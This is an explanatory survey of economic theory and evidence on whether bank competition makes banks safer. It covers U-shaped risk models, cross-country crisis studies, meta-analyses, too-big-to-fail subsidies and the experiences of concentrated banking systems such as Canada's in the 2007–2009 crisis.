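Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The variable z represents conditions that affect every firm, such as a recession, and ε represents one firm's luck. Both are random draws from a standard bell curve. The correlation ρ determines how much each matters. At ρ = 0 firms fail independently, and at ρ = 1 they all fail together. The first term makes each project fail with probability p overall.

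If a bank has very many loans, individual luck averages out, and the share of loans that default, x, depends only on z. The bank earns r on each pound that borrowers repay and loses a fraction λ of each pound on which they default. Its profit per pound lent is r(1 − x) − λx, so it fails if x is greater than

x̂ = r / (r + λ).

Martinez-Miera and Repullo call this the bankruptcy default rate. The probability that the bank fails is the probability that conditions are bad enough to push defaults above it:

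q = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x̂)] / √ρ ).

A higher loan rate raises p, which increases the probability of failure, q (the risk-shifting effect). It also raises x̂, which reduces q (the margin effect).

This example of how they combine uses illustrative numbers, not the paper's calibration. Suppose the bank loses 45% of each loan that defaults, the correlation is 0.2, and the probability of default is 0.01 + r. At a loan rate of 2%, 3% of loans default on average, and the bank survives if no more than 0.02 / 0.47, or 4.3%, default. The inverse normal values of these two default rates are −1.88 and −1.72, so q = Φ([−1.88 + 0.894 × 1.72] / 0.447) = Φ(−0.76), or about 22%.

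| Loan rate | Average share of loans defaulting | Bankruptcy default rate | Probability that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 4.3% | 22% |
| 5% | 6% | 10.0% | 18% |
| 10% | 11% | 18.2% | 18% |
| 20% | 21% | 30.8% | 21% |

If the loan rate rose from 2% to 10% and borrowers did not react, the bank's probability of failure would fall from 22% to less than 1%. But borrowers move to riskier projects, which brings it back up to 18%, so the bank ends up slightly safer. A further rise to 20% would reduce the probability to about 4% if borrowers did not react again, but they take still more risk, which raises it to 21%, so the bank ends up riskier. The probability of failure is lowest, at about 17.5%, when the loan rate is around 8%.

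Loan rates fall as the number of banks rises, so the same pattern appears when Martinez-Miera and Repullo vary the number of banks. Adding a bank to a very concentrated market makes bank failure less likely, because the fall in borrowers' risk outweighs the lost interest, but adding one to a very competitive market makes failure more likely. The relationship between competition and the risk of failure is therefore U-shaped, and banks are safest in moderately competitive markets.

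They proved only the competitive end of the U. As the number of banks grows, the loan rate approaches the zero rate on deposits, and the share of defaults that would bankrupt a bank also approaches zero. Some firms would default even on interest-free loans, so a bank ends up with almost nothing to absorb certain losses. This holds for any default correlation between 0 and 1. For concentrated markets the result could go either way, so they solved the model numerically for a large range of values and generally found a U.

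The U-shaped pattern held when surviving banks could lend again in the next period, and so had a franchise value to protect, though failure became less likely at most levels of competition. It also held when banks competed by setting loan rates instead of amounts. If banks had to pay higher rates to collect more deposits, competition would narrow the margin by both lowering loan rates and raising deposit rates, so the margin effect would be stronger.

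A U-shape is less useful to a regulator than a simple rule, because whether a merger makes banks safer depends on which side of the curve's lowest point the market is on. That depends on default correlations and on how borrowers react to loan rates, both of which are hard to measure.

### Correlation, capital and borrowers' reactions

The table shows which assumptions in the example matter most by giving the probability of failure when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. In the last column, a one-percentage-point increase in the loan rate raises the probability of default by half a point instead of a full point.

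| Loan rate | Original example | Perfect correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Capital of 8% of loans | Weaker reaction by borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22.3% | 3.0% | 17.4% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 17.7% | 11.0% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 21.2% | 21.0% | 26.2% | 7.3% | 4.1% |

With perfect correlation the margin effect disappears, and the bank fails as often as its borrowers do. This is Boyd and de Nicoló's case, in which lower loan rates always make banks safer. A correlation of 0.5 leaves the U in place but moves its lowest point to a loan rate of about 3%, so more competition makes the bank safer over most of the range. If borrowers react less to the loan rate, a higher rate makes the bank safer over nearly the whole range.

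Capital makes the biggest difference. If shareholders provide a fraction k of the money lent, the bankruptcy default rate becomes (r + k) / (r + λ). A bank with 8% capital could survive defaults of almost 18% even if it earned no interest. Because the bank no longer depends on its margin for protection, the dangerous competitive end of the U disappears from the example, and the probability of failure rises steadily with the loan rate. Even with the weaker reaction by borrowers, it rises from 0.1% at a loan rate of 2% to 0.8% at 20%.

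This weakens the case for protecting banks' margins where regulators can enforce a substantial capital requirement. But the argument assumes that the bank's capital stays at 8% whatever happens to competition. A bank that holds more than the minimum can reduce its capital when its loans become safer.

### When banks choose their own capital

Freixas and Ma (2014), in *Banking Competition and Stability*, studied how banks change their leverage, meaning their reliance on debt instead of capital. In their model, capital costs more than debt, but too much debt makes a bank more likely to go bankrupt, so the bank balances the two costs. When competition lowers loan rates and borrowers become safer, the bank takes on more debt, so it may not be safer even though its loans are less risky.

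Their extreme case is a bank that always aims for the same risk of insolvency. To keep its probability of failure at 1%, the bank would need capital of about 19% of loans when the loan rate is 20%, 13% when the rate is 10%, and 6% when it is 2%. By lowering loan rates, competition would then make loans much safer without making the bank any safer, and the bank's shareholders would benefit from putting up less capital.

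Freixas and Ma conclude that the effect of competition on insolvency depends on banks' market power and on how they fund themselves. Competition tends to make banks safer when they have a lot of market power and riskier when they have little, so the relationship between competition and insolvency risk is again roughly U-shaped. They also consider runs by wholesale creditors, professional lenders whose money is uninsured and repayable at short notice. If leverage is fixed, more competition always increases the risk of a run, because lower profits leave the bank with less to cover the cost of selling assets quickly.

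De Nicolò and Lucchetta (2009), in *Financial Intermediation, Competition, and Risk*, also found that competition lowers banks' capital ratios, but concluded that it lowers risk too. In their model, people choose to be bankers or depositors. When competition raises the deposit rate, more of them become depositors, so each remaining banker has more money to invest. De Nicolò and Lucchetta argue that the extra deposits more than make up for the lower margin, and that bankers then choose safer projects. On this account, the franchise-value argument correctly describes an individual bank's incentives but can fail to predict what happens when everyone responds.

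That offset cannot work at every deposit rate. In their model, a bank's chance of success is proportional to (X − R) × I + X × k, where X is a successful project's return per pound, R is the deposit rate, I is the amount of deposits and k is the banker's own money. If R is close to X, the first term is close to zero however large the deposits are.

### When competition makes banks more cautious

In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, banks influence their borrowers' projects only through the loan rate. Real banks also choose whom to lend to, check on borrowers and set conditions. Arping (2014), in *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?*, notes that the benefit of loan competition may be reversed when banks also control the risk of their loans. Each firm may choose a safer project when it pays a lower rate, but a bank that earns less on each loan has less to lose and may shift its lending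 to riskier firms.

In Arping's own model, competition for deposits can make banks more careful. In the franchise-value models, an investment either succeeds or fails, so a slightly thinner margin does not itself make failure more likely. In Arping's model, the return can take any value from zero upwards, and a bank can raise its returns through closer monitoring of its assets, which is costly. When competition raises the deposit rate, the bank needs a higher return to survive and is closer to failure, so it may monitor more even though its franchise is worth less.

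Suppose a bank has £100 of risky assets and £5.50 coming from safe ones. The risky assets return £300 × m × θ, where m is the bank's monitoring effort and θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. With weak competition, the bank owes depositors £102 and m is 0.90, so it fails if θ is below 96.5 / 270, a 36% chance. With stronger competition, it owes £108. Even if it raises m to 0.92, its chance of failure is 102.5 / 276, or 37%. It would have to raise m to about 0.96 to be as safe as before. In Arping's model, banks never increase their monitoring enough to offset the higher cost of deposits, so competition always makes failure more likely.

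In Arping's model, highly profitable banks add capital to protect their future profits, while banks in competitive markets hold as little as the regulator allows. A high enough capital requirement can lead competitive banks to hold more than they must, because shareholders who already have a lot of money at risk may want to add more to protect it.

Competition between two banks can also encourage prudence. Allen and Gale describe a model by Perotti and Suarez in which a bank that survives its rival's failure has a temporary monopoly, which gives each bank a reason to lend prudently and outlast the other. The monopoly lasts only while the authorities leave the failed bank unreplaced, so the reward would shrink if they quickly licensed a new bank or rescued the failed one.

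Arping's result means that the risk of a bank's assets and its chance of failure can move in opposite directions. A regulator might see better-monitored loans in a competitive market and conclude that the banks are safer, even though thinner margins and less capital have made them more likely to fail. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, too, more competition always reduces loan defaults, even in markets where it makes banks more likely to fail. A study of bad loans and a study of bank failures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same banks.

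## What comparisons across countries found, 2003–2023

Theory left economists unsure whether competition makes banks safer, so they turned to data from many countries. By the early 2000s, commercial databases held the financial statements of thousands of banks, and surveys had recorded how more than 100 governments regulated banks. Some researchers compared how often countries had banking crises, while others compared how close individual banks were to failing.

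### Crises in concentrated systems

Beck and colleagues treated each of their 69 countries in each year as one observation. They left out the later years of long crises, which gave them 989 observations and 47 crises. They then used a logit regression to estimate how the odds of a crisis changed with factors including the share of assets held by the three largest banks, economic growth, inflation, interest rates, the exchange rate, past credit growth and income per head.

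Crises were less likely in more concentrated systems. The three largest banks held 72% of assets on average, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in that share lowered the probability of a crisis by about one percentage point, compared with an average of 4% a year. That is a large effect, but crises are rare and the estimate is imprecise. Judging by its standard error, the true effect could be anywhere from a fifth as large to nearly twice as large.

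The result held under many changes to the method, including leaving out the sub-Saharan African countries, where three banks often hold nearly all bank assets, and leaving out the G10 group of industrial nations. Beck and colleagues also looked for a level of concentration beyond which crises became more likely, and found none. But Finland, Norway and Sweden all had crises in the early 1990s, even though the three largest banks in each country held between 85% and 89% of assets.

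Beck and colleagues used each country's average concentration from 1988 to 1997, but 17 of the 47 crises in their study began before 1988. This is a weakness because a crisis can itself change concentration, for instance when healthy banks take over failed ones. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with concentration at the start of the period, using only later years. Crises were still less likely in concentrated systems, but this test included only 20 crises.

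### Why concentrated systems might have fewer crises

Beck and colleagues found more crises in countries that rejected more applications for new bank licences, and in countries that kept banks out of fields such as insurance and securities. They found fewer in countries with more open banking systems. These results are evidence against the idea that concentration prevents crises by weakening competition, because laws that weaken competition should then prevent crises too.

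The effect of concentration also remained when the regression included the laws that restrict competition. If concentration had merely been a sign of weak competition, including those laws should have shrunk or eliminated its effect. Beck and colleagues concluded that concentration must stand for something other than weak competition.

They suspected that concentration was a proxy for diversification, because concentrated systems tend to have larger banks, which can spread their loans more widely. The effect of concentration disappeared when they controlled for the size of the economy, and also when they controlled for average bank size and limits on foreign lending together. They called this evidence exploratory, since none of these variables directly measures how well a bank has spread its loans.

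The comparisons found no support for the argument that a few banks are easier to supervise than many. The effect of concentration stayed the same after controlling for the number of banks, their range of activities and the rules they faced. Countries with stricter capital rules or more powerful supervisors did not have fewer crises. However, most of the information on regulation came from a 1999 survey, conducted after the crises in the sample, so it is weak evidence about what supervision can achieve.

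### Studies in which competition made banks safer

Cihak, Wolfe and Schaeck (2006), in *Are More Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?*, measured competition directly, using the Panzar–Rosse H-statistic for 38 countries, and looked at crises between 1980 and 2003. More competitive systems had fewer crises and went longer before having one.

This result and Beck and colleagues' can both be true, though they sound contradictory. Beck and colleagues also found fewer crises where the law favoured competition, so the safest systems might be those in which a few large, diversified banks compete hard. But H is an unreliable measure of competition, so the countries that Cihak and colleagues counted as competitive may not have been.

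Findings on concentration itself conflict. Boyd and colleagues tested their two opposing models on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. They found that banks in more concentrated markets had a higher risk of failure. De Nicoló and colleagues had similarly reported in 2003 that a country's five largest banks were more fragile where concentration was higher.

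Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2010) followed this up with measures of competition and found that where competition was stronger, banks were less likely to fail, had less risky borrowers, and put more of their assets into loans. One would expect this if lower loan rates lead firms to choose safer projects. In an early draft of their 2006 paper, Boyd and colleagues blamed the mixed evidence partly on earlier researchers, most of whom had used a good measure of risk or of competition, but not both.

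These studies measured the risk of individual banks, whereas Beck and colleagues counted national crises. Both findings could be right if the riskier banks got into trouble at different times, but neither kind of study can show whether they did.

### Market power and individual banks

Berger and colleagues used data on 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries to examine whether market power could make loans riskier and banks safer at the same time. According to Ferreira's summary in *Competition and stability in the European Union banking sector* (2023), banks with more market power had riskier loans but less overall risk. These banks also held more capital, which offset at least part of the extra risk in their loans.

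In *Bank competition and stability*, a 2011 working paper that became a journal article in 2013, Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens asked why the effect of market power on bank safety varies so much between countries. They used data on banks in 79 countries from 1994 to 2009, and measured each bank's market power by its Lerner index and its safety by its Z-score. They compared each bank only with others in the same country and year, so differences in national laws or economic conditions could not produce the result.

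On average, banks with more market power were safer. A fall of one standard deviation in the Lerner index, which would take a typical bank from about 0.12 to about zero, went with a Z-score almost 25% lower. In separate estimates for each country, the average effect was a little smaller but varied widely. In a few countries, banks with more market power were less safe. In the country at the other extreme, the same loss of market power would have more than halved the Z-score.

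To explain the range, Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens treated the estimate for each country as a mixture of the two theories:

β = p × F + (1 − p) × S.

Here β is the estimated effect of market power on safety. F is the positive effect on safety that the franchise-value argument predicts, and S is the negative effect of risk-shifting by borrowers. The weight p, between 0 and 1, is higher where conditions favour the franchise-value argument. For example, if p is 0.7, F is 3 and S is −1.5, then β is 2.1 − 0.45 = 1.65, which happens to be close to the estimated average.

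National institutions can change any of the three numbers. In a country where banks share records of defaults, a borrower who defaults struggles to get another loan, so high loan rates tempt fewer firms into risky projects. If that changes S from −1.5 to −0.5, β rises to 1.95. Generous deposit insurance increases F by worsening moral hazard.

The data mostly fitted these predictions. Competition harmed banks' safety more in countries with better sharing of credit records, more generous deposit insurance, tighter limits on banks' activities, and banks with similar sources of income. The effect of market power was more than twice as strong in countries near the top of the range for deposit insurance as in those near the bottom.

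Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens then imagined a country that responds to a crisis by raising deposit insurance and restricting banks' activities, and whose banks become more alike. Losing one standard deviation of market power would lower the Z-score by 38% in that country, compared with 20% in an average one. The estimates come from past differences between countries, and no country made exactly this combination of changes, so the direction of the result is more credible than the 38% figure.

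Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens found with one of their two methods that competition did more harm where capital rules were stricter. With the other method, the rules made no significant difference. Neither result is what one would expect from Hellmann and colleagues' model, which implies that a high enough capital requirement can stop competition from leading banks to gamble.

They also found signs of the turning point that Martinez-Miera and Repullo predicted. Safety rose with the Lerner index up to about 0.29 and then began to fall, but only about 5% of the observations were far enough past that point for the fall to be statistically significant. For most banks in the sample, more market power went with more safety.

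Because the study compares banks within a country, it can't show whether countries with fewer banks are safer. A bank may have a high Lerner index because its customers have few alternatives or because it has low costs, and a well-run bank is likely to be safer anyway. If every bank in a country gained market power at once, borrowers would pay more at all of them, which could affect stability differently from one bank having higher margins than its competitors.

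### Results from single regions

Studies of particular regions also gave mixed results. Ferreira's review describes a study of 33 sub-Saharan African countries by Brei and colleagues, in which credit risk fell as competition rose, up to a point, and then increased as competition rose further. Cuestas and colleagues found a similar pattern among commercial banks in the Baltic countries. But Tabak and colleagues found nearly the reverse in ten Latin American countries, where banks were most stable when competition was either high or low.

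In *Another look at Bank Consolidation and Financial Stability*, Carbó-Valverde, Pedauga and Rodríguez-Fernández studied 23 OECD countries between 1996 and 2010, using a method that lets the data determine where a relationship changes. They found that market power made banks safer where there were few institutions, but not where there were many. They present this as support for Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model. But in that model market power helps stability most in very competitive markets, so the result fits the model only if the number of banks is a poor measure of competition.

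Ferreira's study covers 784 banks in the 27 European Union countries from 2006 to 2021. She measured competition with a version of the Boone indicator, based on how much market share a bank loses when its costs are higher, and concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. More competition was associated with lower Z-scores, lower profits and less capital. Concentration had no clear effect in her main estimates, though she found a link to higher Z-scores using a second statistical method.

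The concentration results also differed by country. The 322 German banks were safer when their market was more concentrated, while the results for the 129 French banks were mixed. An earlier study by IJtsma and colleagues, which covered 25 EU countries from 1998 to 2014, found that concentration hardly affected the stability of single banks or whole countries.

Ferreira generally included only banks with at least €2 billion of assets in 2021, so the sample would leave out any bank that failed or disappeared in a merger during the two crises between 2008 and 2013. The results describe how competition affected the banks that survived, and those that failed might have reacted differently.

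### Why the results conflict

The table shows what each of the main studies compared.

| Study | Sample | Measure of the market | Measure of safety | What went with more safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 69 countries | Share of the three largest banks | National crises | More concentration, but also laws that favour competition |
| Cihak and colleagues | 38 countries | H-statistic | National crises | More competition |
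| Boyd and colleagues | Banks in the US and 134 other countries | Concentration | Each bank's risk of failure | Less concentration |
| Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens | Banks in 79 countries | Lerner index | Z-score | More market power |
| Ferreira | Banks in 27 EU countries | Boone indicator | Z-score | Less competition |

No two rows have the same pair of measures, so the studies partly address different questions. The distinction between concentration and competition also confuses specialists. Carbó-Valverde and colleagues cite Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine as evidence that concentrated systems are more fragile, but Beck and colleagues found the opposite.

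Studies of banking crises rely on few events. A regression on 47 crises has to separate the effect of concentration from the effects of recessions, inflation, currency collapses and weak institutions, which often occur together. The dates of crises are also uncertain. Beck and colleagues use data that put the United States in a systemic crisis from 1980 to 1992, and they accept that many people would dispute this.

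Boyd, De Nicolò and Loukoianova, in a paper first drafted in 2008, raised a deeper problem with how researchers identify crises. Three of the four criteria that Beck and colleagues used (emergency measures, nationalisations and rescue costs) measure governments' responses to trouble. A modest shock may therefore be recorded as a crisis if the government steps in early, while banks' losses may not be if the government ignores them. They found that the same factors often had quite different effects on shocks to banks and on governments' responses. If a government rescues large banks more quickly than small ones, researchers running a regression could mistake the effect of its policy for the effect of concentration.

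Causation can also run from safety to market structure. When banks fail, the survivors buy them and concentration rises, so concentration can appear to have caused the failures. For a single bank, bad loans reduce income and therefore the Lerner index, so competition can appear to have caused the bank's problems. Researchers try to avoid this by using earlier values of market power, but a bank's problems often last for years, so its low margin last year may reflect the same bad loans as its low Z-score today. Later studies of changes in the law avoid this problem better, because a bank's own troubles rarely cause a law to change.

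The Lerner index and the Z-score are also both calculated partly from profit, so both rise with it. Suppose a bank has revenue of £8 and a marginal cost of £6 per £100 of assets, which gives a Lerner index of 0.25. Its Z-score is 10, and its returns have a standard deviation of 1%. If its revenue rises by 50 pence per £100 of assets for a reason unrelated to competition, its Lerner index rises to 0.29 and its Z-score to 10.5, even though market power has not made the bank safer.

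Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens checked for this by examining the parts of the Z-score separately. Banks with a higher Lerner index also had more capital and steadier profits, so the shared term cannot explain the whole result, though it may explain some of it, since banks build up capital by keeping past profits. They found no significant relationship between market power and the share of loans in arrears, a measure of risk that avoids the shared term. They suggest several reasons, including that bad loans reflect only one kind of risk.

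### Averaging the studies

In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado about Nothing?*, a 2015 working paper and 2016 journal article, Zigraiova and Havranek examined what the conflicting studies find on average. They combined 598 estimates from 31 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier results.

The estimates used different units, so Zigraiova and Havranek converted each one to a partial correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two things move together when other factors are held constant. The formula is

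t / √(t² + df),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is the number of observations minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. The result lies between −1 and 1. They set the signs so that a positive number means competition makes banks or banking systems more stable.

The average coefficient was −0.001. One benchmark, drawn from about 22,000 such coefficients across economics, sets the threshold for a small effect at 0.07. Zigraiova and Havranek also found moderate publication bias, as researchers tended to leave out results in which competition improved stability. Correcting for the bias raised the average slightly, to between 0.005 and 0.065 depending on the method. They then estimated what a study with their preferred methods would find and got 0.038 or 0.022.

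They also tested whether 35 features of the studies affected the results. Estimates were more favourable to competition when researchers used the H-statistic or measured stability as a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a crisis occurred. Estimates were less favourable when researchers used the Boone indicator or accounted for regulation. This fits the pattern in the table, where Cihak and colleagues used the H-statistic and Ferreira used the Boone indicator.

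Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019), in *Another Look at “Bank Competition and Financial Stability”*, reran the meta-analysis with its original code and data and got virtually the same results. They then reread its 31 studies and independently recorded 25,116 values describing their features, about 95% of which closely matched the originals. They also found 35 more studies with 762 estimates, bringing the total to 1,360 estimates.

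The average was again −0.001. It was also close to zero in the new studies alone, which is the strongest support for the original finding because that finding did not draw on them. None of the estimates that corrected for publication bias or assumed the preferred methods differed significantly from zero.

The other findings were less robust, because the study features that seemed to matter varied with how the researchers had recorded them and with the statistical method. Bandaranayake and colleagues therefore give good reason to believe that the average is close to zero, but weaken the evidence that particular measures shift results in particular directions.

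Competition may still matter even though the average partial correlation is near zero. Zigraiova and Havranek suggest that helpful and harmful effects may cancel out, or that the available data and methods cannot detect the effect. The coefficient can also make an important effect on a rare event look small. The same formula converts Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine's result to about −0.08, which barely counts as a small effect, yet their result meant that a large rise in concentration cut the average yearly risk of a crisis by about a quarter.

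## Large banks, state guarantees and supervision in the crisis of 2007–2009

Researchers had few banking crises to compare statistically until the crisis of 2007–2009 added more than a dozen, many of them in rich countries with good public records. It also tested the older claims that a few large banks are easier to supervise than many small ones and that the expectation of a rescue leads large banks to take more risk.

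### How large American banks became too big to fail

In May 1984, investors worried about bad loans pulled their money out of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank with about $40 billion in assets and the seventh-largest in the United States. Federal insurance covered each depositor only up to $100,000, and most of Continental's funding came from larger deposits and from lenders abroad. The FDIC promised to protect all depositors and general creditors in full, and it put in new capital. The creditors took no losses, though the shareholders were left with almost nothing.

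That September the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, told Congress that some banks were too big to fail and that the government would protect all their deposits. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, used an event study to estimate how much investors thought this was worth. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected given how the market moved that day. The difference is called the abnormal return. If a bank's shares usually move in line with the market, and they rise 1% on a day when the market falls 1%, the abnormal return is 2%.

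Shares in the protected banks rose and shares in other banks fell, by amounts that varied with each bank's size and solvency. Investors were reacting to the policy as the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, which differed from what the Comptroller intended.

O'Hara and Shaw showed that the guarantee was valuable to shareholders, but not that it made banks take more risk. A guarantee could even make shareholders more careful by raising the value of the bank's future profits, as the franchise-value argument predicts. This requires that shareholders lose the bank if it fails, as Continental's shareholders did.

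Congress tried to limit bank rescues in 1991 with a law, FDICIA, that made uninsured creditors more likely to lose money when a bank failed. The Minneapolis Fed's *Fixing FDICIA* criticised the law for still allowing full protection when regulators judged that a failure would seriously harm other banks and the economy. Banks meanwhile kept merging. In 1999 the Kansas City Fed's president, Thomas Hoenig, warned in *Financial Industry Megamergers* that governments might be reluctant to close very large institutions, and that the financial system might become less stable and less efficient.

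Frederic Mishkin was more optimistic. In *Financial Consolidation*, published the same year, he accepted that larger institutions could increase systemic risk, but argued that vigilant supervision and "constructive ambiguity" could contain it. Under constructive ambiguity, the authorities do not say in advance whether they would rescue a bank, so its creditors have to allow for a loss. According to the IMF (2014), governments relied on this approach until the crisis, but investors were still paying a premium for large banks' bonds, which suggests they expected a rescue anyway.

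### What an implicit guarantee is worth

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of becoming insolvent in the next year, and its bondholders would then lose 40% of their money. Their expected loss is 80 pence on every £100, and they would want at least that much extra interest. If they think there is a 95% chance that the state would rescue the bank and repay them in full, their expected loss falls to 4 pence. The guarantee therefore saves the bank 76 pence a year on every £100 it borrows.

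The guarantee also weakens the penalty for taking risk. If the bank doubles its chance of insolvency to 4%, bondholders would want another 80 pence without a guarantee but only another 4 pence with one. A bank with £100 billion of such debt would pay £40 million a year for the extra risk instead of £800 million. Professional lenders, who could judge the risk, therefore have almost as little reason to charge for it as insured depositors do.

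The IMF compared three ways of estimating the subsidy. The simplest compares the interest rates on the bonds of large and small banks, but large banks may pay less for other reasons, such as their bonds being easier to sell. A second method uses a bank's share price to work out what insuring its debt against default should cost, and compares that with the actual price. The third compares the credit ratings that some agencies give a bank with and without the support they expect from the state. The IMF considered the last two more reliable.

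| Region | Funding advantage of large banks in 2013, per $100 borrowed | Yearly subsidy to banks of global importance, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least about 15 cents | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 25–60 cents | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 20–60 cents | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 60–90 cents | $90–300 billion |

The dollar figures are rougher than the funding advantages. The IMF obtained them by applying the advantage to all of a bank's liabilities, including insured deposits, which would be cheap even without an implicit guarantee. The top of each range is also three to six times the bottom. But even the lowest estimates are large, and subsidies outside Europe were still higher than before the crisis, though below their peak.

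According to the IMF, the guarantee for a large bank in distress also appeared to be worth more in the United States in 2013 than before the crisis. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, reached a different conclusion. They built a model of how investors value a bank's debt and shares, and fitted it to the accounts and market prices of six of the largest American banks. Before the crisis, prices implied about a 5% chance that the government would let creditors take losses if one of these banks approached insolvency. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), that chance rose to around 10% after the crisis and later to as much as 20%.

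Berndt and colleagues also found that these banks paid roughly 170% more for wholesale debt after the crisis, once they controlled for the risk of insolvency. The remaining subsidy could still be large. In the earlier illustration, if the chance of no rescue rises from 5% to 13%, bondholders' expected loss rises by 160%, from 4 pence to about 10 pence, but the guarantee still saves the bank about 70 pence of the original 80. In the model, the chance of a rescue is still about 87% on average.

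The disagreement with the IMF may be due to the methods, because neither can directly measure a guarantee that was never stated. Both estimates indicate that investors still considered a rescue likely. Neither measures how much extra risk the guarantee caused banks to take. Canadian banks probably had a similar guarantee, yet they did not need rescues on the American scale.

### Six countries with a few large banks

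Countries with a few large banks had different experiences in the crisis, so concentration alone is not enough to make banks safe or dangerous. The table gives approximate figures for six of these countries. The last column shows the gross cost to the state by 2011, before any later recoveries, and its figures come mostly from a database of crises by the IMF economists Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia.

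| Country | Largest banks | Their assets relative to GDP | Main public support | Gross cost, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Four | 1.7 times | Guarantees of deposits and wholesale debt | No significant cost |
| Canada | Six | 1.6 times | Loans and purchases of insured mortgages | No significant cost |
| Switzerland | Two | 6 times | Capital for UBS and purchases of its bad assets | 1% |
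| United Kingdom | Five | 3.5 times | £66 billion of capital for two banks, loans and guarantees | 9% |
| Ireland | Six | 3 times | A guarantee of nearly all bank debts, then €64 billion of capital | 41% |
| Iceland | Three | 9 times | Protection of domestic deposits and capital for new banks | 44% |

Iceland's three main banks collapsed within about a week in October 2008. They had borrowed mostly in foreign currencies, which Iceland's central bank could not print, so it could not keep them going. The government moved domestic deposits and loans into new banks and left most foreign creditors to take losses. Even so, the cost was the highest in the table. An implicit guarantee is worth only as much as the state can pay, and Iceland's banks had grown too large for the state to cover.

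On 30 September 2008 Ireland's government guaranteed almost all the debts of six banks, about twice the country's annual output. The banks turned out to have made enormous losses on property loans, and the cost of covering them helped push Ireland into an international bailout two years later. The two countries protected creditors to very different degrees but faced similar costs, although they measured and recovered those costs differently.

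In Switzerland, UBS lost heavily on securities based on American mortgages. The government gave it 6 billion francs of new capital, and the central bank agreed to take over up to $60 billion of its assets, of which it took about $39 billion. The government and the central bank both later made a profit, partly because markets recovered. A further fall in the value of those assets could have left the central bank with large losses, so the profit does not show that the rescue was safe.

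The countries that paid most had banks several times the size of their economies. Size relative to GDP therefore seems a better guide than the number of banks to how much damage a failure might do, but it did not indicate where the crisis would start. In the United States, where it began, bank assets were smaller than annual output, partly because much lending took place outside banks. Six countries are also too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them. Australia's banks benefited from Chinese demand for the country's minerals, and house prices did not collapse in either Australia or Canada.

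### Why Canadian banks held up

Supporters of concentration cite Canada most often. According to the IMF, three banks held more than 60% of the country's banking assets at the time, and the six largest now hold 94% (IMF 2025). The C.D. Howe Institute (2024), a Canadian think tank, counts no significant bank failure in nearly 30 years, but warns against concluding that Canada has contained the risk of bank runs.

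Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, expected banks to hold more capital than international rules required. It also generally limited a bank's assets to 20 times its capital, regardless of how risky they were judged to be. Neither Britain nor Switzerland had such a limit. At the end of 2007, the capital of UBS, a Swiss bank, was around 9% of its risk-weighted assets, but its shareholders' equity was less than 2% of its total assets. A limit like Canada's would have forced UBS to shrink or raise a great deal of capital before the crisis.

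But capital does not explain most of the difference between Canadian banks and others. *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (Huang and Ratnovski, 2009) compares the pre-crisis balance sheets of the 72 largest commercial banks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with how the banks fared in the crisis. Three features were associated with distress: equity below 4% of assets, too few assets that a bank could quickly turn into cash, and heavy reliance on wholesale funding instead of deposits. Canadian banks resembled their foreign peers in most respects, but they relied more on deposits.

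In *Why have Canadian banks been more resilient?*, a summary of their research, Ratnovski and Huang report that a bank's use of deposit funding was the most robust predictor of how well it did in the crisis, and that Canadian banks were in the top quarter of the sample on this measure. Wholesale lenders can refuse to renew their loans within days, as they did in 2007 and 2008, while households with insured deposits rarely withdraw them.

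This explanation is partly related to concentration. Large Canadian banks have branches throughout the country and sell households many services, which helps them attract and keep savings. Ratnovski and Huang also mention that Canadian banks' assets grew more slowly than those of American banks, so they needed less funding from other sources. But a concentrated market does not ensure a stable supply of deposits. Britain's large banks also had national branch networks, and several had lent far more than their customers deposited. Deposits are stable partly because the state insures them, so Canada's funding advantage depended partly on state support.

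Canadian law required a borrower with a small down payment to buy insurance that repaid the bank if the borrower defaulted. A government agency, the Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation, provided most of this insurance, and the government also backed much of what private insurers sold. Canadian banks made few subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) and kept more of their mortgages than American lenders did, so they had more reason to care whether borrowers could repay. The insurance left taxpayers with much of the risk on Canada's riskier mortgages. Canadian house prices did not fall as far as American ones, so this arrangement did not face that test.

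Canadian politicians said the country's banks had needed no bailout. Macdonald (2012) disputed this in *The Big Banks' Big Secret*, a study for a think tank critical of the banks. He estimated that support from the Bank of Canada, the US Federal Reserve and Canada's mortgage agency peaked at C$114 billion in March 2009, or 7% of GDP. By his estimates, peak support for each of three banks exceeded its stock market value, and for CIBC it was almost one and a half times that value. The Bank of Canada did not publish what each bank borrowed, so Macdonald inferred part of the total from changes in the banks' monthly balance sheets.

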